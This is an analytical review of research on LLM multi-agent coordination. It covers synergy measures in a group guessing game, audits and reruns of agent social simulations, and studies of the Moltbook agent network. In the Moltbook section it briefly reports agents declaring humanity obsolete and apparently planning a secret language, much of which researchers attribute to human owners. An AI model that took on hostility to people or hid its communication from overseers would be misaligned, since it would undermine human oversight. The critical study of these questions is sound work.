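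The practical criterion gives strong statistical evidence of a small effect. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the shuffled values, the median group scored 0.07 bits, where perfectly predicting whether an error is high or low would score 1 bit. At least a quarter of the groups scored below zero. Measured against the naive binary searchers, the median was 0.11 bits.

Only 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the practical criterion, fewer than chance would produce, yet Fisher's method gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This is possible if many groups have fairly low p-values that stay above 0.05, or if a few have extremely low ones. For the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3 per cent of groups passed, but the combined p-value was 1. The combined p-value evidently depends on more than the share of groups that pass, so the test on the median is easier to interpret.

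Success rates for GPT-4.1 were similar under all three prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas clearly helped Gemini and Qwen3. Adding the instruction to think about others brought further improvement only with Llama-3.1-70B, and that two-point gain could easily be due to chance. Tests of emergence capacity were positive for all four models when Riedl pooled the conditions, but the practical criterion gave no combined evidence for Gemini (p = 0.662) or Llama-3.1-8B. I₃ was not significant for Qwen3 even with all the conditions pooled.

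Riedl also looked for a link between synergy and success in the GPT-4.1 groups, using only the first ten rounds. Neither synergy nor redundancy on its own predicted success. Groups with more of both did better (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim as well as different contributions. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy, and estimated this effect at 3.4 percentage points (p = 0.053), with a confidence interval that starts at zero.

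### Different agents, or different roles?

To find out whether agents took on roles, Riedl fitted three statistical models to each group's guesses. In the simplest, all agents behave alike apart from changes that affect everyone in a round. The second lets some agents guess consistently higher than others, and the third also lets their guesses change at different rates. If a more complex model fits significantly better, the agents differ in that respect. With GPT-4.1, more groups had such differences when the agents had personas, and more still when the prompt also told them to consider the other agents.

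Lasting differences between agents are not necessarily useful. Depending on the prompt, 80 to 92 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B groups contained significant differences, yet most of them failed the game. In the plain condition, where every agent had the same prompt, 64 to 89 per cent of groups contained significant differences across the four additional models. Riedl attributes differences between plain agents to random variation and drift.

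The two shuffles support the idea of roles less than Riedl suggests. More groups had a significant G₃ against the block shuffle than against the row shuffle, which Riedl takes as a sign that synergy depends on identities that persist through time. The difference does suggest that order in time matters. But if a group's G₃ is significant against the block shuffle and not the row shuffle, swapping guesses between agents didn't significantly lower it, so it can't depend much on which agent made each guess.

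Human players show more clearly what a role in this game looks like. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, ran the game with several models in groups of 2 to 17 and compared them with human groups of the same sizes. When the feedback also included the size of the error, 19 per cent of the people in large groups kept the same guess for the whole game. If nine players keep their guesses fixed, the tenth can find the right total by binary search. No model player in the study kept the same guess for a whole game.

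Models also overreacted. When the total was 30 too high, human groups lowered it by about 23 on average and model groups by about 42. This didn't always make models slower. In groups of 4 to 7 with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback, DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned before answering needed 7.6 rounds on average, compared with 10.8 for people. A group can therefore finish quickly even if its agents keep changing their guesses and don't settle into steady roles as people do.

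### Coordination on request

The theory-of-mind prompt instructs agents to consider what roles others might be playing, such as guessing higher or lower, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Agents that then take complementary roles are doing what the prompt describes. Riedl acknowledges this and presents the result as evidence that prompts can steer a group. Prompts were randomly assigned to groups, so the experiment shows that the added instruction changed group behaviour, but not that agents would discover such roles without it. Social simulations whose prompts determine their outcomes have the same problem.

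Riedl also never tested the instruction without personas, so it is unclear whether it would work on otherwise identical agents. Neither a group's particular personas (p = 0.239) nor their diversity seemed to affect its success. Riedl suggests that agents only need some marker around which to differ. The agents often drew on their personas in their explanations. For example, one justified a middling guess by its experience of herding cattle.

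Qwen3's agents often reasoned in endless circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. This happens because the other agents have changed their guesses too. For Qwen3, Riedl added a line to the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. This stopped the circular reasoning, but it also told agents to keep their guesses unchanged, which is what people do in this game to steady the group. Some of the stability in Qwen3's groups may therefore come from that line.

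### One signal heard by everyone

Agents that receive the same feedback can appear to coordinate without taking any account of one another. In a two-agent game where the total is too high only if both guess high, the feedback works like the target that is 1 only when both coins are 1. If each agent responds to the feedback by a fixed rule, the pair's next guesses depend on both present guesses together, and the measure detects synergy. The agents really do interact, because they influence each other through the total, but two thermostats in one room would also interact in this way.

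Riedl's naive binary searchers are meant to account for this. They receive the same kind of feedback and follow a fixed rule, and the practical criterion stayed positive after Riedl subtracted their behaviour. This excludes only that rule, and GPT-4.1 may follow another, which all ten copies would share. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports that more than 20 models could coordinate without communicating by choosing options that stand out, known as focal points. Riedl proposes that agents in the theory-of-mind condition converge on a focal point. This could happen because each agent has thought about the others, or because copies of one model tend to respond in the same way to the same feedback.

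Shuffling can't separate these possibilities, because the agents made every guess in the record after receiving their own group's feedback. Riedl and Rosas similarly warn that a pattern involving several parts need not come from a mechanism involving several parts. A new experiment could separate the possibilities by giving ten agents the feedback recorded in a different group with the same target, so that all ten receive the same signal but none can affect it. If I₃ rose just as much under the theory-of-mind prompt, the agents' apparent coordination would come from the shared signal and the shared model. If it rose only when the agents' own guesses determined the feedback, the coordination would depend on their influence on one another.

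## Social simulations rerun without leading prompts

In many experiments that simulate human society with language-model agents, researchers prompt for the behaviour they then report, as Riedl did with the theory-of-mind prompt. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed six principles for such experiments, checked published studies against them, and reran five experiments with the suspect parts changed. In a 2026 revision, they conclude that many reported collective behaviours are artifacts of method. Their reruns show that prompt wording can change how a population behaves, but they don't always show that the original behaviour was spurious.

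### Six principles

The principles came from a pilot review of 39 papers, only four of which met all six.

| Principle | What it requires | Pilot papers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in traits such as age, job or personality | 26 |
| Interaction | One agent's output reaches another agent | 26 |
| Memory | Agents keep something from earlier rounds | 25 |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't tell agents to behave as the researchers expect | 19 |
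| Unawareness | Models can't work out the purpose of the experiment from the prompt | 19 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 19 |

The five experiments the team reran include examples of each flaw. In a 2023 study of how social networks grow, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia gave agents no profile beyond a name and a number of friends, so a model's bias toward certain names could determine who became popular. *Herd Behavior* (2025), by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, lacked interaction because an agent was shown a ready-made summary of its peers' answers, and the peers could not respond to the agent. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2025) included a game of telephone in which each agent reworded the message it had just received and passed it on, so it had no earlier rounds to remember.

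The clearest case for Minimal-Control is *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), a simulation of how fake news spreads. Its prompt included a statement that people often prefer information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and an instruction for agents to do the same.

*Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) is the source of the examples for both Unawareness and Realism. According to social balance theory, three people tend to end up either as mutual friends or as two friends with a common enemy. A weaker version also allows three mutual enemies. The prompt told an agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative, which makes the theory easy to recognise. Cisneros-Velarde compared the results with the theory instead of with data on real friendships.

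### The audit

For the main audit, Zhou and colleagues registered their plan in advance and searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026. Three language models screened 2,575 records by majority vote and kept 350 papers, which reported 576 studies. The vote matched human reviewers' decisions on 97 of 100 sampled records. Language models also extracted facts about each study, such as whether its agents had roles or memories, and fixed rules turned these facts into verdicts.

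The team tested Minimal-Control by giving six models each study's prompts and stated goal. A study failed if at least three models found wording that could steer agents towards the goal. Overall, 50.6 per cent of prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. As in the pilot, studies met the first three principles more often than the last three. The team treats its compliance rates as upper bounds, because it left out studies with missing information and researchers who don't publish their prompts may have more flaws to hide. But it has only moderate confidence in the finding on steering, since the models were generally stricter than human reviewers.

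The team tested Unawareness by giving six models the instructions from each experiment and asking them what the experiment was about. The models identified it in 65.2 per cent of cases. In an earlier version of the audit, which used instructions from 34 papers, GPT-4o and Qwen3 identified the experiment in 52.9 per cent of cases. The models were often better than human annotators at recognising classic experiments.

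Recognising an experiment matters because people may behave differently once they guess what a researcher expects. Psychologists call the cues that reveal those expectations demand characteristics. But the team's question itself contained such a cue, because it asked the model to name the social phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". As in the naming-game dispute, a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while taking part.

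Cisneros-Velarde had searched the agents' explanations for signs that they recognised social balance theory. Of 230,400 explanations by agents on Llama 3 70B, only three contained the term "social balance", and none contained "structural balance" or "clustering balance", the names of the theory's two versions. The word "dissonance", which the theory uses for the discomfort of an unbalanced relationship, appeared more often, in up to 13.8 per cent of explanations in one setting. Zhou and colleagues report that agents in their runs frequently cited the theory by name. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although Cisneros-Velarde did not search for the name of Fritz Heider, the psychologist who proposed the theory.

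### Five reruns

The changes to the prompts ranged from deleting a few words to replacing the whole procedure. In paraphrase, three of them were:

| Experiment | Original instruction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | People favour information that fits their beliefs, and you should too | The sentence is left out |
| Telephone game | Pass the message on in your own words, as accurately as you can | Pass the message on in your own words |
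| Social balance | You like B, B dislikes C and you like C. Will your new opinion of B be positive or negative? | Think back over your conversations and rewrite your opinion of the others |

The fake-news rerun is the best controlled, because its prompts differed only in the sentence on confirmation bias. In each run, thirty GPT-3.5 agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds, which only two of them had been given at the start. Across six stories, each run three times per prompt, 56.11 per cent of agents believed the story at the end when the prompt included the sentence, compared with 32.78 per cent when it didn't. Small wording changes elsewhere made agents somewhat more sceptical, but the gap remained, so the sentence probably caused it.

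The effect therefore shrank, but a third of the agents still came to believe the story. *From Skepticism to Acceptance* also claimed that the spread of fake news depended on its topic and on the agents' traits, as it does among people. A fall in the overall number of believers doesn't refute this, and topic still mattered in the rerun, where agents soon rejected nearly all the scientific misinformation, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator.

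In the telephone game, the team sent each of 20 texts along chains of 15 agents and measured how close in meaning each version stayed to the first. Without the request for accuracy, the meaning drifted significantly faster. In several rounds, the results were closer to those of a third group, told to be as inaccurate as possible, than to those of the original chains. The high accuracy of the original chains therefore depended on the instruction. The gradual distortion that makes the game interesting still occurred without it, and was stronger.

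The neutral prompt still includes an instruction to use their own words, which requires agents to change the message. If the team had removed that instruction and kept the request for accuracy, agents might have copied the text exactly, with no distortion. Neither prompt tests how agents pass on messages when nobody has told them how.

For the herd effect, the team replaced the summary of other agents' answers with a conversation. GPT-4o-mini first answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions alone, then talked with peers that the team had told to favour a different answer. It changed its answer less often than in the original set-up, and in some conditions the effect disappeared. The new version has more interaction, but the peers' opinions are still scripted. It also makes the peers' agreement easier to miss, because the agent sees four turns of conversation instead of a list of eight identical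 answers. The drop may therefore be due to this weaker signal, rather than evidence that the agent's conformity in the original set-up was only role-play.

### The social-balance baseline

Zhou and colleagues report that the share of balanced groups fell from 60.73 to 34.37 per cent when agents had personalities and had to infer one another's relationships from conversation. They attribute most of the fall to Unawareness. In a separate comparison, adding Interaction alone barely changed the share, while Profile lowered it by 14 per cent and Unawareness by 26 per cent.

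The first of these figures does not seem to come from the prompt they describe as the original. Cisneros-Velarde had tested Llama 3 70B with three words for how one agent regards another. The prompt also included a reminder of either the agent's own attitude to the other agent (homophily) or the other agent's attitude to it (influence). Each combination had 640 runs.

| Word in the prompt | Balanced groups, homophily | Balanced groups, influence |
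|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 76.56% | 87.50% |
| Appraisal | 100.00% | 54.69% |
| Opinion | 18.75% | 26.88% |

The average of these six figures is 60.73 per cent. A single set of 640 runs could not have produced that number, since 388 balanced groups would be 60.63 per cent and 389 would be 60.78. But the prompt that Zhou and colleagues print as the original uses the word "opinion" with homophily, and Cisneros-Velarde found that only 18.75 per cent of groups were balanced in that condition. Balance in the rerun was higher than that.

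Replacing "opinion" with "appraisal" raised the share of balanced groups from 18.75 to 100 per cent under homophily. That rise is three times as large as the fall in the rerun. Both words make the theory about equally easy to recognise, so recognition can't explain a difference this large. The outcome clearly depends on the prompt, but the rerun doesn't show that awareness of the theory is the reason.

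Neither version of the prompt shows whether agents balance their relationships. Suppose each agent in a group of three is friendly to each of the others 84 per cent of the time, whatever anyone else does. All six attitudes will then be positive in 0.84⁶, or about 35 per cent, of groups. That is about the same rate as in the rerun, even though no agent responds to the others. Llama's balanced groups in the original study were overwhelmingly all-friendly. Testing for balance would require an isolated baseline, in which agents revise their opinions without learning what the others think.

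### Neutral prompts are also choices

An effect that disappears under a new prompt depended on something in the old one. This doesn't prove that the old result was false or that the new one shows how agents naturally behave. In the fake-news experiment, for example, the neutral prompt still tells agents to play a person with given traits, and GPT-3.5 was trained to be cautious about unverified claims.

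Human experiments use leading instructions too. A psychologist may ask volunteers to repeat a story as accurately as possible, and a simulation that copies this experiment should give its agents the same instruction, because removing it would make the comparison with people worse. The instruction becomes a problem if the researcher then presents the agents' accuracy as spontaneous.

Zhou and colleagues, in their revised version, allow researchers to program a human trait into the agents if the aim is to learn what follows from it, as Schelling did with his rule about neighbours. Telling agents to show confirmation bias would be acceptable in a study of how that bias affects a population, but not in a study that claims to have discovered it.

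The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. The reruns used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, whereas the recognition figure of 65.2 per cent comes from newer, stronger models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that one design change shifted a measure of polarisation by 76 percentage points with one frontier model and by 1 point with another. A single rerun on one model therefore can't show whether an effect is robust.

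Researchers have begun to apply the principles to their own work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of companies, funders and a regulator, keeps words such as "gaming" and "Goodhart" out of every agent's prompt to avoid telling agents that they are expected to cheat on tests. This reduces the risk of leading them, but a model may still recognise an experiment when the prompt doesn't name the theory, as with the social-balance prompt. As a stronger check, Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on old texts. One such model, Talkie-13B, has a cutoff of 1930, so it can't have read Heider's theory, which dates from 1946. If its agents still formed balanced groups more often than isolated agents did, they could not be reciting the theory.

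### Likeness to people and real interaction

The six principles combine two standards: whether a simulation resembles human society, and whether its agents produced the result by affecting one another. Realism belongs to the first standard, and Profile mostly does too. Larooij and Törnberg (2026) address this standard in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* when they ask how such models can be grounded in evidence about people. Interaction is essential to the second standard. Minimal-Control and Unawareness help to exclude rival explanations under both.

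A population can meet the second standard and fail the first. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' naming game had no personalities and saw only letters and points, so they would fail the Profile principle. They still reached agreements they could not have reached without one another. Zhou and colleagues accept that their principles don't apply when researchers want to know only what a population of machines does.

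A simulation can also look lifelike without any interaction, such as when a single model writes the lines of every speaker in a conversation. *Is this the real life?* (2024) compared this setup with separate agents that each had private information. The models did better when one of them wrote everything, and struggled when agents lacked information about one another.

The fifth rerun, on network growth, shows that the two standards can give different results. De Marzo and colleagues had reported that agents form networks in which a few members have very many friends, as on social media. Their newcomers saw how many friends each member had. In the rerun, each newcomer instead chatted with every member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose three as friends. A few members still ended up with very many friends. In the earlier version of the paper, a straight line on a logarithmic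 plot fitted the new networks better than the old ones (R² of 0.93 against 0.56), and its slope was closer to that of Twitter data. The revised version uses a more rigorous statistical test, since such lines can also fit other distributions well. The networks in the rerun had only 300 members, because every newcomer had to talk to everyone.

In the original experiment, agents saw a list of how many friends each member had. Each choice could therefore influence later ones, because an agent that gained a friend looked more popular to the next newcomer. The rerun, meant to correct that experiment, hides the numbers and has agents chat before choosing a friend. This removes the feedback unless members mention their friends in conversation. Popular members in the rerun may simply have had profiles that every copy of the model liked, or have joined early and met more newcomers. The rerun may therefore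 show less collective behaviour than the original, even though chatting is more like how humans choose friends.

Meeting all six principles doesn't establish interaction either. Smallville was among the four pilot papers that did so, although it had no isolated baseline.

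## Moltbook: people, instructions and model defaults

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Its agents belong to many thousands of people, who instruct them in private, so researchers cannot rerun it with suspect wording changed, as Zhou and colleagues could with other teams' simulations. Researchers have only the public record of posts, comments and votes, and they disagree about how much can be learned from it.

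### How agents join and what makes them post

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, where agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. People can read the site but are not supposed to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs and connects to a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Owners can shape an agent through text files such as SOUL.md (its personality), USER.md (its owner) and MEMORY.md (what it should remember). *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these files stay on the owner's side, so nobody can read them from Moltbook.

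According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner then installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, and the agent adds the site to its heartbeat, the schedule on which OpenClaw wakes it. At each check, the agent downloads another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows its checklist, which is to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. The checks were at least four hours apart at first and 30 minutes apart from 5 February. An agent's prompt therefore combines its owner's files, Moltbook's checklist and other agents' posts. Only the posts are interaction between agents. The owner can also tell the agent what to write at any time.

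Within days, agents were claiming to be conscious, preaching a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and apparently planning a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". But the security company Wiz soon found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

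De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed Moltbook until 6 October 2026 and counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, the site was still receiving about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents were becoming active daily. Meta bought the platform, according to a Reuters report cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

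### Reading human influence from timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents had made on their own. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts / average gap

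If the gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.18. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV is 1.44. Li left out comments because agents also comment in reaction to events. Li classified only accounts with at least five posts in the site's first fourteen days.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of all accounts |
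|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | 82.4% |

Among the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to analyse, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. The method put nearly 88 per cent of all accounts in neither group.

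It can also misclassify the rest. No person prompts any of the invented agents below after setup.

| Behaviour of the agent | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly check | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks every four hours and posts at random, one time in four | 0.87 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for five days, apart from one gap of 44 hours | 1.3 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every half hour for five days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |

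The last two cases could easily have occurred. During the period Li studied, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's figure, and changed the heartbeat interval on 5 February. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the outage. The method can also err in the other direction. If an owner writes a sermon into SOUL.md and the agent posts it every four hours, the agent would be classed as "autonomous" even though its owner wrote the message.

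Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active in March had irregular timing. Their typical gaps were under four minutes, and often under one, so no person could have prompted them one post at a time. Unlike Li's test, this analysis included comments, but it shows that irregular timing is poor evidence of human prompting.

### The outage as a natural experiment

Li's main check on the method used the outage that followed the security breach. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to confirm that agents with irregular timing depended on people.

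Two problems weaken the comparison. Li's classification puts the overall share of irregular accounts at 54.8 per cent, not 36.9, and Li does not explain the difference. The outage also left a very long gap in the record of any account that posted both before it and just after it. This gap raises the account's CoV, so some of the early returners may have counted as irregular only because of the outage.

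Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart, and attributes the rise to these agents resuming before people did. Elsewhere in the paper, human-influenced agents returned first. Li presents both results as support for the method, but the outage was a weak test if either order of return would have supported it. Li's other checks didn't support the method, since neither the content of posts nor the owners' X profiles were significantly associated with timing.

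### Tracing the viral episodes

For six viral topics, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the topic was before and after the outage.

| Topic | Timing of first author | Fall after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
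| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no topic began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first authors could be classified. Autonomous accounts are rare enough that four accounts picked at random from those with enough posts to classify would include none about half the time.

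The keyword search may also have matched the wrong posts. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest matching post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Language models routinely write such text, although Li considers the post too sophisticated for an agent to have written unaided.

A topic's decline after the restart doesn't show that it came from people either. Talk of "my human" fell further than three of the four topics that Li attributes to people, but Li traces it to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A topic can also fade because it is no longer new.

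Li has much better evidence about comments. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The obvious explanation is that a single operator was running a script, although the comments were varied.

Zerhoudi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had just one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71 per cent of these had neither a profile picture nor a description. People certainly steered some of what happened on Moltbook, but nobody has measured how much. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that it is difficult to tell an agent's own decisions from its user's prompting using public traces alone.

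### When the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied changes to Moltbook's instruction files, a cause that leaves clearer traces. The 41 copies saved by the Internet Archive show six changes between 31 January and early March. For each change, the team compared activity in the week before with activity in the week after, but used only four days after the last one. The final column below adds other events that could have affected the comparison.

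| Date | Change | Before and after | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect | Security breach and outage |
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% | Four accounts flooded the site with comments |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | Actions per new agent on its first day: 32.9 to 4.0 | Flood of token posts on 9 February |
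| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the largest submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 | The same flood fell in the week before |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 | Looser rules on following, in the same update |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 | The earlier figure included the surge after 25 February |

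*MoltNet* by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a study of Moltbook's first month, reports that on 9 February agents published 356,389 posts containing a line of code for creating tokens, 96 per cent of all posts that day.

The limits of 8 February probably reduced activity, because the drop was large and the limits applied directly to what the team measured. The evidence isn't perfect, since new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day when the limit was three, and accounts that only created tokens would also have lowered the average number of actions. If Moltbook's server blocked anything over the limit, the drop does not show that agents obeyed an instruction.

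The evidence that the cryptocurrency ban worked is weaker. The number of cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent, but their share of the submolt's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Other posts must therefore have fallen by nearly 80 per cent, although the ban didn't apply to them. Cryptocurrency's share did drop to 15.1 per cent in the week before 25 February, so the ban may have worked slowly.

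Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the halving of posts in March to a new line in the checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". They may be right, but posting remained well above its level before the surge. The same checklist made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. It also added an instruction to upvote anything the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, while the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. These results fit poorly with the team's conclusion that agents ignore general advice but carry out explicit steps, although four days is a short time to test it.

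### What stayed the same

When a behaviour persisted through all six changes, Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to the language models. Their examples are an agreeable tone, similar vocabulary in every submolt, and profiles that sound alike, with 62 per cent describing the agent in terms of AI or technology. The explanation is plausible, since language models tend to be agreeable, but persistence alone can't establish it, because many instructions persisted too. In all 41 copies of the files, every example of how to post used the submolt "general", which received 63 per cent of all posts. The team rightly attributes that pattern to the instructions, even though the pattern also persisted. An agent may also write its profile only once, in which case later changes to the checklist wouldn't affect the profile.

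The division between behaviours caused by instructions and those caused by the model is uncertain. For example, over the whole period, 91.4 per cent of post authors never commented under their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the checklist, which for weeks had no step for reading replies, but they also list it among behaviours caused by the model.

To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare different models under the same instructions. Moltbook's public data don't allow this, since only 1.5 per cent of profiles name a model. The company could run a better experiment on instructions, because every agent downloads its checklist from Moltbook's server. It could randomly assign agents to receive one of two versions on the same day, so that outages, floods and news would affect both groups alike.

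Even the imperfect evidence matters for claims about collective behaviour, because a shared file could lead thousands of Moltbook agents to post less in the same week without any agent influencing another. The drop could be mistaken for a norm of restraint that the agents had developed.

### Human-like patterns of attention

De Marzo and colleagues compared more than four million Moltbook posts with earlier findings about people on Reddit and Twitter. As on human sites, most posts got few comments and a very small number got thousands. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the share with a given number of comments fell roughly as a power law of that number, with an exponent of 2.22, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. The team suggests that agents follow majorities and prefer what is already popular, but the study had no comparison without interaction, and several other causes could produce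 the same pattern.

Suppose five features, such as being long or asking a question, attract comments to a post. Each is present in half of all posts, independently of the others, and triples the expected number of comments. A post with none of them gets 1 comment on average, and a post with all five gets 243. One post in 32 has all five, and these posts receive 24 per cent of all comments, even though no agent in this example responds to what others commented on. With many more features of this kind, the distribution approaches a lognormal, which fits Moltbook's full data better than a pure power law does.

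Features of posts seem to affect engagement on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85 per cent of posts with 500 or more words received some engagement, compared with 17 per cent of those with ten words or fewer. A feed that puts popular posts at the top and agents that copy one another's choices would each concentrate attention further. The shape of the distribution of attention can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

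The second human-like pattern is how interest in a post fades. De Marzo and colleagues divided the comments a post gained in each half hour by those it already had, and found that, as on Twitter, this fraction fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age. But a post that gained ten comments every half hour would show almost the same curve. After five hours it would have 100 comments and gain another 10 per cent in the next half hour, and after 50 hours it would have 1,000 and gain 1 per cent. The measured exponent, −1.23, is steep enough to show that commenting did slow down, but it doesn't show why. Newer posts pushing older ones down the feed would be enough to cause the slowdown.

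Upvotes behaved less like those on Reddit, where they grow in proportion to comments. A Moltbook post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the checklist prompted agents to comment but didn't prompt them to vote until March. This could explain why votes are scarce, but if agents were equally reluctant to vote on every post, upvotes would still grow in proportion to comments. De Marzo and colleagues tested four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected them all.

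### Upvotes, norms and hostility

Feng and colleagues report that agents respond to social rewards, enforce local norms and pick up hostility from one another. They did not compare any of these findings with a condition in which agents did not interact.

To test whether rewards affected posting, they found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came later. If upvotes had no effect, that share would average about half. It actually ranged from about 60 per cent for agents with the highest karma, Moltbook's running score of approval, to about 35 per cent for those in the middle of the ranking. Many agents therefore posted less after their most upvoted post. The high share among agents with the most karma may only mean that agents that keep posting collect more of it.

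An agent's posts also became less similar to its profile after its most upvoted post. But Feng and colleagues show elsewhere that this similarity falls anyway during an agent's first week. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, conclude the opposite, that agents ignore feedback. A randomised experiment could settle whether agents respond to feedback. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe one on a human site, in which a single upvote made later upvotes 32 per cent more likely.

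The evidence for norms comes from reactions to the token posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them in submolts devoted to other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints. In one, an agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning lines of code. A model shown such a feed might well complain without having learned any local norm, which could be checked by testing isolated agents. The complaints would also count as enforcement only if they affected the accounts posting tokens, and the team didn't measure whether they did.

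Of the comments under hostile posts, 13.7 per cent were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. Hostility may spread from posts to comments, or a divisive subject could make both hostile. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 36 per cent of political content as toxic, compared with 0.5 per cent of technical content. Comparing threads on the same subject would help separate the two explanations. A stronger test would be to show an agent the same thread with and without the hostile comment.

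Feng and colleagues did use a shuffled comparison for one result, on whether agents post about the subjects in their profiles. They paired posts with randomly chosen profiles and set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. Only 5.8 per cent of posts exceeded it when paired with their own agent's profile, so profiles had little connection with what agents posted. This is good evidence about individual agents, but not about their influence on one another.

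Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) studied negative feeling more broadly in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* and concluded that replies tend to neutralise it. Their totals provide a simple baseline.

| Tone | All comments | Replies to negative posts or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 19.6% | 29.7% |
| Neutral | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| Positive | 26.6% | 17.0% |

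Replies to negative content were more often negative and less often positive than comments in general, and no more likely to be neutral. The team also reports that its measures changed when it shuffled reply partners and the order of events. Shuffling partners can show that replies are related to what they answer, but it also breaks up shared subjects, so it can't separate contagion from the effect of a shared subject.

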